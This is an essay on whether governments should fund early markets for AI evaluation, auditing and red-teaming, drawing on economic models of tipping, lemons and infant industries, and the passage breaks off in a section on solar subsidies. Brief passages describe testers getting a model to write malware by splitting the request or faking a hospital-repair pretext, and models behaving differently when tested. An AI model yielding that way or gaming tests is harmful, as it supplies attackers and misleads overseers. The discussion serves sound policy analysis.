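# Early public investment in markets for AI evaluation, auditing and red-teaming

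## What AI evaluation services are, who pays for them, and what public investment could change

AI assurance produces evidence about whether an AI system is safe, secure or compliant with a set of rules. Its main services are evaluation, auditing and red-teaming, provided by organisations ranging from small nonprofits to consulting firms and government institutes. The customers who get most attention are frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. In July 2026, outside safety testing still depended on these companies agreeing to take part, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Governments are deciding whether to fund and buy these services now, while the industry is young, in the hope that a private market will later support itself.

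### One model release, three services

Suppose a frontier developer plans to release a model that can write and run code by itself for hours. Six weeks before launch, it gives an outside team access to run an evaluation, a structured test of what the model can do or tends to do. The testers might give the model two hundred hacking exercises of increasing difficulty and count how many it finishes without help. They would then run the set again, because the same model can pass an exercise once and fail it the next time. The product of this service is a measurement. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, published a summary of a real evaluation of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes building evaluations that reliably measure what the assessors intend as notoriously difficult. A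 model that recognises a test may also behave differently in ordinary use.

Other testers do red-teaming, which means trying to make the model fail or cause harm so that the developer can fix the weaknesses. For example, a model may refuse to write malware when a tester asks outright. The tester then splits the request into innocent-looking pieces, or pretends to be repairing a hospital network, and after many attempts gets working code. The developer fixes that weakness and the tester looks for another. Red-teaming produces a list of failures, but a short list can mean either that the model is robust or that the testers didn't try hard enough.

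An audit is an independent check of a developer's systems, practices or claims against stated criteria. Suppose a developer has promised not to release any model that scores above a certain level on a hacking test until only a handful of employees can copy its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). An auditor would read the access logs, interview the security staff, check whether the reported score came from the final model or an earlier version, and ask who approved the launch.

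Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set a demanding standard for this work. Their auditors would have deep access to non-public information and would examine the whole company, including models that it uses only internally. They sort audits into four assurance levels. At the lowest, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors still lean heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet technically feasible. (Miles Brundage heads AVERI, an institute that develops AI auditing, so he has a stake in the idea.)

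A developer might update its model three weeks after launch. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion that was accurate when issued can mislead within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically once their assumptions stop holding. A developer therefore has to buy audits repeatedly.

In practice, these services overlap. OpenAI groups its outside testing into independent evaluations, reviews of its own test methods (close to an audit), and sessions in which subject experts try the model on real tasks, which can become red-teaming. None of this testing certifies that a model is safe. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers the science not yet mature enough for evaluations to give confident assurance that a system is safe.

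### Who sells, and who pays

METR, a leading supplier of AI evaluations, is unusual for a market supplier because it is funded mainly by donations from foundations and individuals. UK AISI is also among its funders, and METR has a small contract with the European AI Office, the EU body responsible for general-purpose AI. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it accepts a large amount of free use of the companies' models. Donors therefore cover the salaries for its work with developers, who contribute access and computing.

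Other research groups depend on philanthropy too. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress, lists a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 from the funder Coefficient Giving. Such support is too unpredictable and too small for a field that has to grow, according to an article in Tech Policy Press.

Companies also sell AI evaluation services. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients (Curi 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). Scale AI announced that it was the first independent model evaluator for the US government's AI safety institute. UL Solutions, a product-testing company, already works on AI-enabled products. In *Scaling Laws*, its chief scientist, Slone (2026), discussed organisations that put AI into their own products and operations, a part of the market that tends to get less attention than frontier AI.

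Developers have their own reasons to bring in outside evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, mentions confirming safety claims and filling gaps in expertise. It also leaves the timing and depth of an assessment to the developer, which suits the developer but is a problem for others who want to rely on the result.

### The search for trusted evaluators in September 2026

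The question of who should do this work became urgent after OpenAI's autonomous agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and named METR as an example. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise. Within days people were arguing about whether the obvious candidates were fit for the job.

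Some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing testing groups were too close to the leading companies, Curi reported. Paul Christiano, the spouse of one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had recently moved to METR. Critics also objected to ties with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long funded work on AI risk. METR's spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Companies and safety officials said the field has always been small and that former lab staff are good at judging models. Both sides can be right, because most people who know how to test frontier models learned to do so at or near the companies that build them.

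Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, went further. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argued that METR as an organisation would probably have to step aside under the independence rules for financial auditors. He also pointed out that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives METR. That second objection seems more serious, because it would apply even to an evaluator with no social ties to the industry.

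The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control, take no payment that depends on their findings, and have no other significant business with frontier developers. A large consultancy might struggle to meet the last condition. The letter also calls for funding that would continue after an unfavorable report, but doesn't specify who should provide it. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed the letter, according to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026).

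The forum's own members soon came under the same suspicion. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traced shared staff and donors among its twelve organisations and their links to industry. Days later, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argued that the employment check in AEF-1, the forum's independence standard, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It also argued that no rule in the standard can remove the fear of losing future access.

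The White House preferred to let the industry police itself. "These people are not 12-year-olds," an official told Curi. Companies later pledged in a White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) named METR, SecureBio (a biosecurity nonprofit) and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, the victim of the summer's attack.

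OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, before buyers and sellers had agreed on what the product was. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that researchers complained the access was far narrower than Altman had promised, and that OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet.

### Why the market may supply too little

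Part of the benefit of a safety test goes to people who don't pay for it. Suppose a thorough test costs $2 million and saves the developer an expected $1.5 million in lawsuits and repairs, and everyone else an expected $5 million in fraud and break-ins. The developer buys the test only if its own benefit exceeds the cost, so nobody orders it, even though its total benefit to society of $6.5 million exceeds its cost.

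Rehse, Valet and Walter argue in *Safe AI Made in the EU* that the market underinvests in making generative AI safe, and they propose public rewards for reaching measured safety milestones. Their argument is about safety technology in general, but it also applies to testing, and trusted evaluators would have to measure the milestones. In the example, a subsidy of a little over half a million dollars would be enough to get the test done. Testing the next model would require the same subsidy again unless tests had become cheaper or more valuable to the developer.

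Evaluators also lose when rivals copy their methods. A team may spend a year working out how to measure whether a model conceals its intentions. If it publishes the method, rivals can run the test for little more than the cost of computing, but if it keeps the method secret, outsiders can't check the work. A developer that has seen the test questions can also train its model on them, after which a good score means little.

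MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI kept its questions secret from Google when it tested Gemini. After both parties approved the code, the encrypted questions and the model's weights went into a sealed computing environment at Google. Google never saw the questions, AVERI never saw the weights, and only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers. Secrecy keeps a test usable for longer, but it doesn't by itself repay the cost of developing the test. Public money could pay that cost once for everyone, at least until new models make the testing method obsolete.

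The hardest problem is that buyers can't tell good work from bad. Economists call a service a credence good when the buyer can't judge its quality well even after buying it. After a car repair, for example, the driver can tell that the car runs but not whether it needed the new part. Similarly, if an evaluator reports that a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, and a year passes without an attack, the buyer still doesn't know whether the evaluator was careful or just lucky. If careful and careless reports look alike, customers have little reason to pay extra for care, and careful evaluators must do less thorough work or lose business.

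A developer may even prefer a lenient report, so Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. In the September dispute, outsiders looked at marriages, donors and office space because they could not judge the quality of the evaluations. The same difficulty limits what a subsidy can do, because money that simply pays for more tests will also pay for poor ones.

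### What governments can do, and how to tell whether it worked

Public tools differ in whom they pay and in which of these problems they touch:

- Grants give evaluators money in advance for research or staff. This is push funding, which pays for effort whatever comes of it, and it suits methods that anyone can copy.
- Subsidies to buyers, such as vouchers or tax credits, lower the price of a test and leave the customer to choose the tester.
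- An advance market commitment is a binding promise to pay a set price for a product that meets a specification once it exists. Pinsent (2024), in *[Linkpost] How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)*, describes it as an incentive to develop products that lack a natural commercial market. It is a form of pull funding, which pays for results or sales, and it needs somebody to write the specification.
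- Procurement rules make an audit a condition of selling AI to the government. Brundage and colleagues want the strictest rules in areas such as health and defence.
- Legal duties oblige developers to undergo testing whether or not they sell to the state. A commentary in Fortune (2026) predicts that one such proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would turn independent verification into a field of its own and give insurers a basis for covering AI risks.
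- Accreditation is formal recognition by an authority that an assessor is competent and impartial, and it goes most directly at the credence problem. California moved in this direction in September 2026 with laws that set standards for verification organisations and create a registry of evaluators, Johnson reported.
- Public bodies can do the testing themselves, as UK AISI does. Scale AI argues that private testers spare governments the cost of building that capacity, an argument that suits a company selling tests. The risk on the public side is crowding out, where free government testing displaces private work that would otherwise have taken place.

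Supporters of early public spending hope for a self-sustaining market, which could mean three things. In the loosest sense, subsidies have ended and customers cover the costs, whatever their reason for buying. In a narrower sense, customers cover the costs because the law requires them to buy, much as the law helps guarantee the fees of auditors of listed companies. In the strictest sense, there is no subsidy or legal duty, and customers pay because the evidence is worth the price to them. A government might be content with a market that rests on a legal duty, but it should then give much of the credit to the law and ask what the early spending added.

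An extra complication in AI is that METR's main claim to independence is its refusal to take money from the developers whose models it evaluates. Evaluators paid directly by developers could not make that claim. Preserving this independence would require another source of funding or an intermediary between the developer and the evaluator.

The case for investing early depends on the claim that temporary public spending has a lasting effect on the market. That claim fails if the market would have grown just as well without the spending, if demand falls back when the money stops, or if customers keep buying only cheap, lenient checks. Judging it therefore requires comparing the volume and rigour of testing some years after the spending ends with a reasonable estimate of what would have happened otherwise. The claim also makes sense only if the market could settle into more than one state, and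 a temporary push could help it reach the critical mass of adoption needed to move from one to another.

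## When a market tips, and when a temporary subsidy is enough

In an ordinary market, a subsidy works only while it lasts. If a government pays part of the price of bread, people buy more, and when the payments stop, sales fall back to roughly their earlier level. A temporary subsidy can have a lasting effect if each purchase makes the next one cheaper or more attractive, which economists call increasing returns.

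### How an early lead becomes permanent

The economist W. Brian Arthur worked out the standard model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and half initially prefer A while the other half prefer B. Each purchase makes the chosen technology a little better for later buyers, because its makers learn from use. At first people follow their own tastes, and A's lead over B rises and falls at random. But if A happens to get far enough ahead, its accumulated improvements outweigh the preference for B, and from then on every buyer chooses A.

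To win over B's natural customers, A needs a lead equal to the strength of their preference for B divided by the value that each adoption adds. If they value B at 10 more than A, and each adoption of either technology adds half a unit to its worth, they switch once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead. If A's natural customers would switch only when B led by 60, A wins about three times in four, but B can still take the market through a run of early luck. An observer who knew every cost and every preference couldn't predict the winner. With diminishing returns, by contrast, the leader becomes less attractive as it grows, so buyers turn to whichever technology is behind, and early accidents have no lasting effect.

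Arthur concluded from this that a government that knows which outcome it wants should intervene at the outset, when a little money can still determine which technology wins. Once a market has locked in, the leader's advantage widens with every sale, so a subsidy to the loser achieves nothing unless it is large enough to drive the leader out. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), the published version of the argument, adds that buyers' expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse.

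AI assurance has some of the features that make a market tip. An evaluator that has tested ten models already has software for running the tests, a negotiated access contract, and staff who know where models tend to fail, so its eleventh test should cost less. Reusable tests and trained staff therefore correspond to the improving technology in Arthur's model. But his model lets improvements accumulate without limit, and a hacking exercise that was too hard for last year's models may be useless for testing this year's. Arthur himself noted that two technologies can share the market if the gains from adoption level off.

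OpenAI's remark that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet suggests that this part of the market hasn't locked in. By Arthur's reasoning, a push is cheapest at that stage. But officials also know least then about which kind of evaluation to support, and Arthur admitted that the eventual returns to a technology may be hard to determine.

### What one customer gains from the others

Adoption can also encourage further adoption by making a product more valuable to other customers. Katz and Shapiro (1985) described this, now called a network effect, in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*. In their model, a buyer gains r + v(y) − p, where r is the product's value to that buyer on its own, p is the price, and v(y) is the extra value from a network that the buyer expects to have y members. Each additional member adds value, but less than the one before.

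They listed three sources of the extra value. A telephone is directly more useful when more people have one. A popular computer attracts more software. A popular car has more mechanics who can repair it, which is why foreign carmakers at first had trouble selling to Americans who knew the service network was thin.

The telephone comparison fits audits poorly, because a developer can learn about its own model even if nobody else orders an audit. The other two comparisons fit better. Customers learn to recognise a seal by seeing it often, and a developer with a recognised seal doesn't have to explain to each customer what the auditor did. If many developers use the same audit framework, more people train in it, and a developer that adopts it can find an auditor without waiting six months.

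Buyers choose based on how large they expect each seller's network to be, so a market can have more than one outcome in which those expectations prove correct. If customers expect a seller to dominate, they pay more for its product, and it does dominate. Katz and Shapiro found that their model has only one outcome when all the products are compatible, because then there is only one network to join. For assurance, compatibility would mean shared standards for reports, with the same definitions and severity scales, so that a customer who can read one evaluator's report can read them all.

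Private firms may not supply those standards. In the model, firms with good reputations or large networks tend to oppose compatibility even when it would make society better off, because it lets small rivals share the benefit of the larger firms' size. Small firms tend to want compatibility even in some cases where it isn't worth the cost. Overall, the industry's incentive to become compatible is too weak. A government might therefore achieve more by paying for a common reporting format than by paying for extra reports in five incompatible formats.

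### An invented market for audits

Suppose a market has 100 AI developers, and let x be the share that already have a rigorous audit. The numbers are invented, and amounts are in thousands of dollars. An audit is worth 20 + 100x to a developer. The 20 is the value of what the developer learns about its own model, and the 100x grows as more customers recognise the audit's seal. An audit costs 80 − 20x, which falls as the market grows because tests and trained staff become easier to find.

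An audit's value equals its cost when x is 0.5, which is the critical mass. Above that point, an audit is worth more than it costs and the market grows by itself until x = 1, when every developer pays 60 for an audit worth 120. Below it, developers who have to pay for their own audits drop out.

Suppose a donor has paid for the first ten audits and then leaves. At x = 0.1 an audit is worth 30 and costs 78, a gap of 48. A subsidy of 30 changes nothing, since developers would still lose 18 on every audit. A subsidy slightly above 48 brings them in. Suppose too that auditors can take on only ten more developers each year, that each audit lasts a year, and that developers judge the seal by the previous year's share. The market then develops like this, with the last column adding up what all the audits are worth minus what they cost:

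| Year | Share audited at the start | One audit is worth | One audit costs | Audits that year | Gain or loss that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30 | 78 | 20 | −960 |
| 2 | 20% | 40 | 76 | 30 | −1,080 |
| 3 | 30% | 50 | 74 | 40 | −960 |
| 4 | 40% | 60 | 72 | 50 | −600 |
| 5 | 50% | 70 | 70 | 60 | 0 |
| 6 | 60% | 80 | 68 | 70 | +840 |
| 7 | 70% | 90 | 66 | 80 | +1,920 |
| 8 | 80% | 100 | 64 | 90 | +3,240 |

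The government covers the losses of the first four years, about $3.6 million, and adds a token payment in the fifth to get the market past the balance point. It can then end the subsidy. If it stops after the third year, it will have spent $3 million with no lasting effect, because at 40% an audit still costs 12 more than it is worth and developers won't renew.

Expectations could make it much cheaper to tip the market. If developers in the first year believed that 90% of them would soon have audits, they would value the seal at 110 and pay 78 for it without a subsidy. A government might get the same result by promising to cover early buyers' losses if too few others joined. The promise would be useless if nobody believed it, but if developers did, enough of them would join that the government would pay nothing, which is the advantage over a grant.

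Real developers also differ. A company that sells to hospitals may want an audit when only a fifth of its rivals have one, while a company that makes games may never want one. Arthur expected such variety to blur the sharp thresholds in his model without removing the tendency to tip. A bigger practical difficulty is that no government knows where the thresholds are. Chicago Booth's *Tipping the Balance* remarks that tipping may be easy to spot but can be tricky to measure, and an official in year three can't look up whether the critical mass is 50% or 80%.

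A market may have no critical mass. If customers cared less about the seal, the audit might be worth only 20 + 30x, with the other numbers unchanged. Even at x = 1, with every developer audited and costs as low as they will go, the audit would be worth 50 and cost 60. The subsidy would have to cover that gap of 10, at $1 million a year, for as long as the government wanted the audits.

The subsidy might still be worthwhile if each audit spared the public more than $10,000 in harm. But it would then be a permanent public service, or a case for a legal duty, and nobody should present it to a finance ministry as an investment that will pay for itself. The two markets look similar in their early years, because adoption rises and costs fall in both while the subsidy lasts. A government could tell them apart only by watching whether developers' willingness to pay was rising as fast as the first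 version requires.

### When customers can't tell rigorous from lenient

So far everyone in the example has known what they were buying. Arthur also assumed that buyers know every version of both technologies and the return each will bring. The economist George Akerlof asked what happens when buyers don't know what they are getting.

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to explain adverse selection, in which the price that buyers will pay for an average product drives away sellers whose product is better than average. Suppose that quality runs evenly from 0 to 2, that an owner values a car at its quality, and that a buyer values the same car at one and a half times its quality. Every car should change hands, since the buyer always values it more. But only the owner knows the quality. At a price of 1, owners offer cars with a quality of up to 1, so the average car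 on sale has a quality of 0.5 and is worth only 0.75 to a buyer. If the price falls to 0.75, owners of the better cars withdraw, the average quality falls to 0.375, and the average car is worth about 0.56 to a buyer. At any price, the average car on sale is worth less than that price to a buyer, so no car is sold.

Akerlof's explanation is that the reward for good quality goes mainly to sellers as a group, because it raises the average quality by which buyers judge them all. Similarly, a careful AI evaluator's work makes people trust "audited" models, which also benefits careless competitors who can use the same word.

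In the invented market, a lenient audit costs 25. Customers can't tell it from a rigorous one, so it earns the developer the same 20 + 100x and breaks even at x = 0.05. The donor's ten rigorous audits have already pushed the market past that point, so the first honest auditors have in effect made it profitable for dishonest ones to enter. At x = 0.1, a developer loses 48 on a rigorous audit and makes 5 on a lenient one.

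If the government now offers 50 for any audit, the rigorous audit yields a profit of 2 and the lenient audit a profit of 55. Developers buy the lenient one, as they would have without the subsidy, so subsidizing audits in general doesn't change which audit they buy. Market growth doesn't help either, because the rigorous audit never costs less than 60. Even when every developer has an audit, the lenient one saves 35.

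A rigorous-only subsidy would have to cover that difference permanently, and somebody would have to check which audits deserved it. If somebody can check, it makes more sense to show customers the result. Suppose an accreditation body marks the rigorous audits, and customers then value a lenient one at only 10. No developer will pay 25 for a lenient audit, so the market returns to the original example, with a critical mass of 0.5 and a subsidy that can end. This suggests making quality visible first and subsidising volume afterwards.

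MIT lecture notes describe the full disclosure principle as a rough inverse of the lemons principle. If sellers can prove their quality cheaply, the best do so, then the next best, and eventually buyers become suspicious of any seller who stays silent. This would create strong demand for audits among AI developers, but only if audits gave outsiders proof they could believe, which a lenient auditor's certificate would not.

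Akerlof's remedies were guarantees, brand names and licensing. The first two rely on buyers eventually discovering bad quality. A seller pays when a guaranteed engine fails, and a customer avoids a restaurant chain after a bad hamburger. Buyers of AI audits have fewer chances to discover bad quality because an audit is a credence good. That leaves licensing, as with doctors and lawyers, but Akerlof warned that institutions of this kind tend to concentrate power, with bad consequences. The way auditors earn their fees also matters, and is the subject of a game-theoretic model of licensed private regulators.

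Whether a lenient market lasts depends on why developers buy audits. If they buy them to impress customers, and customers slowly learn that the seal means little, its value may fall below even 25 and the market may disappear, as in the car example. If a law requires an audit and accepts any auditor, developers will keep buying the cheapest. A careless definition of success would include this second market because it covers its costs without a subsidy.

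### The tests for an infant industry

Economists have debated for about two centuries when a young industry deserves temporary help. Most of the debate concerns tariffs, but the conditions also apply to subsidies. In *The Principles of Political Economy*, Mill opposed protection in general but allowed one economic exception, for cases where one country is better than another at a trade only because it started sooner, and nobody in the second country will bear the losses of catching up. He thought a temporary duty might then be reasonable, if there was "good ground of assurance" that the industry would later manage without it. He also wanted a strict time limit, with the protection shrinking during its later years.

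Charles Francis Bastable added a second condition in 1887. As well as becoming profitable, the industry must eventually gain more than it lost early on, measured in present value, as a guest on The 1991 Project's *Episode 2* explains. The invented market passes Mill's test in year six, when developers buy audits without help, but passes Bastable's only in year eight. At the end of year seven the accumulated gains are still $840,000 short of the early losses, even before discounting. If a new kind of AI system made the tests and the staff's experience worthless at that point, the government would have created a self-sustaining market and still have wasted its money, at least judging by the developers' accounts alone. Safety benefits to the public would count against that loss. Bastable's test is perhaps the harder of the two for a service like this, because the systems it examines change within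 months.

A private investor may not put up the $3.6 million without some hope of recovering it, even if the country as a whole would gain. Sidgwick made this point about new industries in *The Principles of Political Economy*. The usual reason is that other firms can use the knowledge the investment produces. *When and how should infant industries be protected?* (Melitz, 2005) models an industry in which every domestic firm learns from every other firm's production, so no firm considers the future savings when it decides how much to make. Evaluators whose rivals copy their methods are in a similar position, and the same reasoning supports public money for training that employees can take to another employer.

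Melitz also worked out that the subsidy should never exceed the difference between today's cost and the cost once learning is complete, and that it should stop when the learning stops. In the invented market at x = 0.1, that difference is 18 (78 minus 60), while the gap is 48. Cheaper tests alone therefore justify less than half of the subsidy, and the case for the other 30 depends on customers coming to care about the seal. People who justify early spending by pointing to falling costs, often using solar panels as their example, would need a separate argument for that part.

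A planner who could adjust the subsidy freely would cut it as costs fell. Melitz notes that this takes information about the pace of learning that the planner may not have, and that recipients may lobby against the cuts. He therefore found an advantage in import quotas, whose protection weakens automatically as the domestic industry improves. Assurance has no imports to restrict, but a fixed annual budget would similarly reduce the subsidy per audit as the number of audits grew. In the invented market, $1.1 million a year shared equally among all rigorous audits would pay about $55,000 each in the first year, then $37,000, $28,000 and $22,000, always more than the gap. Nobody would have to decide each year whether to cut the rate, but the scheme would cost $800,000 more over the four years than a perfectly informed planner would spend.

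Some historical evidence suggests that temporary protection can work. The American Economic Association (2017) describes how Réka Juhász used the wartime disruption of trade between Britain and France as a natural experiment. British cotton goods became much more expensive to smuggle into some parts of France than others. Before the blockade, French cotton spinning was small and scattered, with its largest concentration in the south. Afterwards its centre was in the north, where the blockade gave the most protection. Because the war determined which regions were protected, the result can't simply reflect officials backing places that would have done well anyway. The evidence is weaker on Bastable's test, because growth in northern spinning doesn't by itself show whether France gained more than its consumers lost. Cotton yarn is also easier for a buyer to inspect than an AI audit, which limits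 the comparison.

### Redirecting research

Subsidies can also change what people invent. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy that makes goods from a clean and a dirty input, where researchers can choose to improve the machines for either. Researchers prefer to build on the more advanced technology, so if dirty machines start ahead, they tend to stay ahead. A temporary tax on dirty innovation and production can reverse this. Once clean machines have caught up, researchers choose to work on them because it is more profitable, and the policy can end.

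The result holds only if the two inputs are close enough substitutes. If production still needs a good deal of the dirty input, a temporary intervention won't be enough. Audits easily meet this condition, because a developer can readily replace a lenient audit with a rigorous one. But it can switch back just as easily, and if customers can't see the difference, it will choose by price.

In the invented market, research would have to bring the cost of the rigorous audit down from 60 to about 25 before it could win on price alone. That could happen, because much of the cost of an evaluation is skilled labour, and software agents may take over a lot of it. But the same agents would make lenient audits cheaper too, so research has to close the cost gap between the two. A grant for automating rigorous audits might do that, while a voucher for audits in general mostly pays people to use what already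 exists.

### The quarrel over the typewriter keyboard

All these arguments for acting early assume that markets do get stuck. The most famous example is the QWERTY keyboard layout. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) described how Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his early typewriter to stop the type bars from jamming. Around 1880 there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival designs without type bars soon removed the original reason for the layout. But touch typing arrived late in the 1880s, and its teachers used QWERTY. Employers bought the machines typists knew, and learners chose the layout employers had. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

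Trained typists kept the market from switching keyboards, because they couldn't easily change their habits, even though manufacturers could change the keys cheaply. David added that few employers had any reason to pay for retraining, because a typist could take the skill to another firm. Auditors could have the same effect on AI assurance. If the first few thousand learn to check documents against a list, developers will organise their records to suit them, and switching to an approach that requires testing the model itself will mean retraining everybody. Public funding for training would then influence the market for much longer than public funding for individual audits.

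David called QWERTY "the wrong system". A rival layout, patented by August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey in 1932, was supposed to be much faster, and David cited US Navy experiments in which the gain repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. The Library of Congress (2023) puts the reported gain in the Navy's test at about 74%. It also notes that Dvorak was by then a Navy commander whose job was to find ways to speed up production, so the test may not have been neutral. In 1956 the US government's purchasing agency ran its own trial and decided to keep QWERTY.

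Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed the typing experiments and ergonomic research and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. They argue that people kept it because it was good enough that switching wasn't worthwhile. *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996) argues more broadly that the past obviously influences the present, and that the interesting claim is the stronger one that markets trap people in choices that no longer make sense. According to a critical survey on FindLaw, that claim holds only if a better alternative exists, people know about it, and switching doesn't cost too much. Few examples meet all three conditions.

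Defenders of the idea, including David, distinguish whether history selected the outcome from whether the outcome is bad. Countries drive on the left or the right for historical reasons, and neither side needs to be worse. Arthur's model shows only that an inferior technology *can* win. David wrote in his original article that the QWERTY story was an illustration, and that how much of the world works this way was an open empirical question. This reply is fair, but if the lasting state of a market is merely different from the alternative, a government has no reason to spend money on changing it. The critics seem to have the better argument about keyboards, and anyone who wants a subsidy for AI assurance needs evidence from that market.

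Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that people can resolve many network effects through ownership and contract, without the state. Their argument is especially strong for frontier AI, where the customers that get the most attention are a handful of companies that already have an association. If all they lacked was a shared reporting format or a critical mass of buyers, they could arrange it in a few meetings. Thousands of smaller firms that build AI into their products would find it much harder to coordinate, so the case for public help with coordination is stronger in their market.

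But a contract between developers and evaluators doesn't help a public that can't judge what they have agreed to. The preference for lenient audits would return after any temporary intervention that left quality hidden, because it doesn't come from an accident of history. So the doubts about QWERTY weaken the case for subsidising adoption among the largest developers, but the case for paying somebody to check the evaluators is largely unaffected, because it rests on Akerlof's argument about hidden quality.

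## Solar panels: subsidised demand and falling costs

Advocates of early public support cite solar panels more often than any other case. In 1980 panels cost about $29 to make per watt of output in full sun, in 2015 dollars. By 2012 the cost was about $1, and at the end of 2025 panels sold for $0.09 a watt. For much of that time, governments paid people to install them, most famously in Germany. It is less clear how much of the fall in cost was due to these subsidies.

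### What Germany promised

Germany's renewable energy law of 2000, the *Gesetz für den Vorrang Erneuerbarer Energien*, guaranteed a price, known as a feed-in tariff, for each unit of electricity that a renewable plant fed into the grid. A household or firm that put up solar panels could require the nearest suitable grid operator to connect them, take all their electricity ahead of other sources, and pay at least 50.62 euro cents (99 pfennigs) per kilowatt-hour. Wind plants got 9.10 cents at first, and small hydroelectric plants got 7.67. Lawmakers based each technology's rate on its actual generating cost, according to the IEA's *Renewable Energy Sources Act (Erneuerbare-Energien-Gesetz EEG)*, and solar was by far the most expensive.

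Each owner kept the same rate for 20 years, but the rate for new plants fell by 5% a year from 2002. A family's roof that generated 2,500 kilowatt-hours a year would earn about €1,270 a year if the panels were installed in 2001, but about €1,140 if they were installed in 2003. Buyers therefore had a reason to hurry, and manufacturers knew that next year's customers would be able to pay a little less. SBZ, a German trade journal, attributed the boom to both the 99-pfennig rate and a programme of cheap loans for 100,000 solar roofs.

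The money came from electricity customers rather than the state budget. Grid operators paid the owners and spread the cost across the country, so that every electricity supplier had to buy the same proportion of renewable power at the average price. Suppliers passed this cost on in their bills. The encyclopedia article *Feed-in tariffs in Germany* puts the total surcharge at €2.4 billion in 2004 and €20.4 billion in 2013, by which time it was a serious expense for households. These totals cover solar, wind and other renewables.

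Parliament had originally set a limit on the guarantee. Once subsidised panels reached 350 megawatts in total, it would lapse for plants built after the end of the following year. By the end of 2003, a revised *Gesetz für den Vorrang Erneuerbarer Energien* had dropped the limit and offered small rooftop plants 57.4 cents, more than the original rate. The yearly 5% cuts resumed in 2005.

Those cuts were too slow. The cost of making a panel fell by about 11% a year between 2001 and 2012, so late buyers could get a better deal than early ones. Panels are only part of the cost of an installation, which weakens the comparison. In 2012 lawmakers replaced the yearly cuts with monthly ones, according to Climate Change Laws of the World's *Renewable Energy Sources Act (EEG, latest version EEG 2023)*. By mid-2014 the solar rate was falling by 1% a month, or about 11% a year. Melitz's warning that a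 planner may not know how fast an industry is learning fits this episode well.

### The learning rate

The learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls each time cumulative output doubles. ITRPV (2026), an industry roadmap published by the German engineering association VDMA, calculates a rate of 26% for solar panels from 1976 to 2025. Philipps and Warmuth (2026), in *Photovoltaics Report*, give 26.7%.

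At a learning rate of 26%, a panel that costs $1.00 today will cost 74 cents after cumulative output doubles once, then 55, 41, 30 and 22 cents after the next four doublings. Five doublings therefore multiply cumulative output by 32 and cut the cost by 78%. The general formula is C = C₀ × (q/q₀)^(−b), where C is the cost, q is cumulative output, and C₀ and q₀ are their starting values. The learning rate equals 1 − 2^(−b), so a rate of 26% corresponds to a b of about 0.43.

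Doubling cumulative shipments of solar panels takes far less output early on than it does later. By the end of 2003 manufacturers had shipped only 3.1 gigawatts in total, so buyers in one large country could substantially speed up the next doubling. Cumulative shipments have since doubled ten times, to 3,178 gigawatts. At the 2025 pace of 706 gigawatts a year, the next doubling will take four and a half years. This difference in scale is the best argument for subsidising early, provided that making more panels is what lowers their cost.

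The 26% figure measures prices, not costs. Overcapacity was one reason prices dropped so sharply in 2023 and 2024, and at the end of 2025 factories could make about 1,460 gigawatts of panels a year, twice what they shipped. The figure also depends on the years chosen. ITRPV's rate for 2006 to 2025 alone is 40.8%, which would reduce a price of $1.00 to 7 cents after five doublings.

Nemet (2005), in *Technical Change in Photovoltaics and the Applicability of the Learning Curve Model*, found the same sensitivity in older data. One price survey gave a learning rate of 26% and another 17%. If output grew by 15% a year, the higher rate implied that panels would reach $0.30 a watt in 2039 and the lower rate in 2067, both of which turned out to be far too late.

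A more basic problem is that the curve shows only a correlation. More sales may make panels cheaper, but lower prices also increase demand, and university research can cut costs before anyone has bought a panel. So a government that pays for a doubling can't assume that it will cause a 26% reduction.

### How much the subsidies contributed

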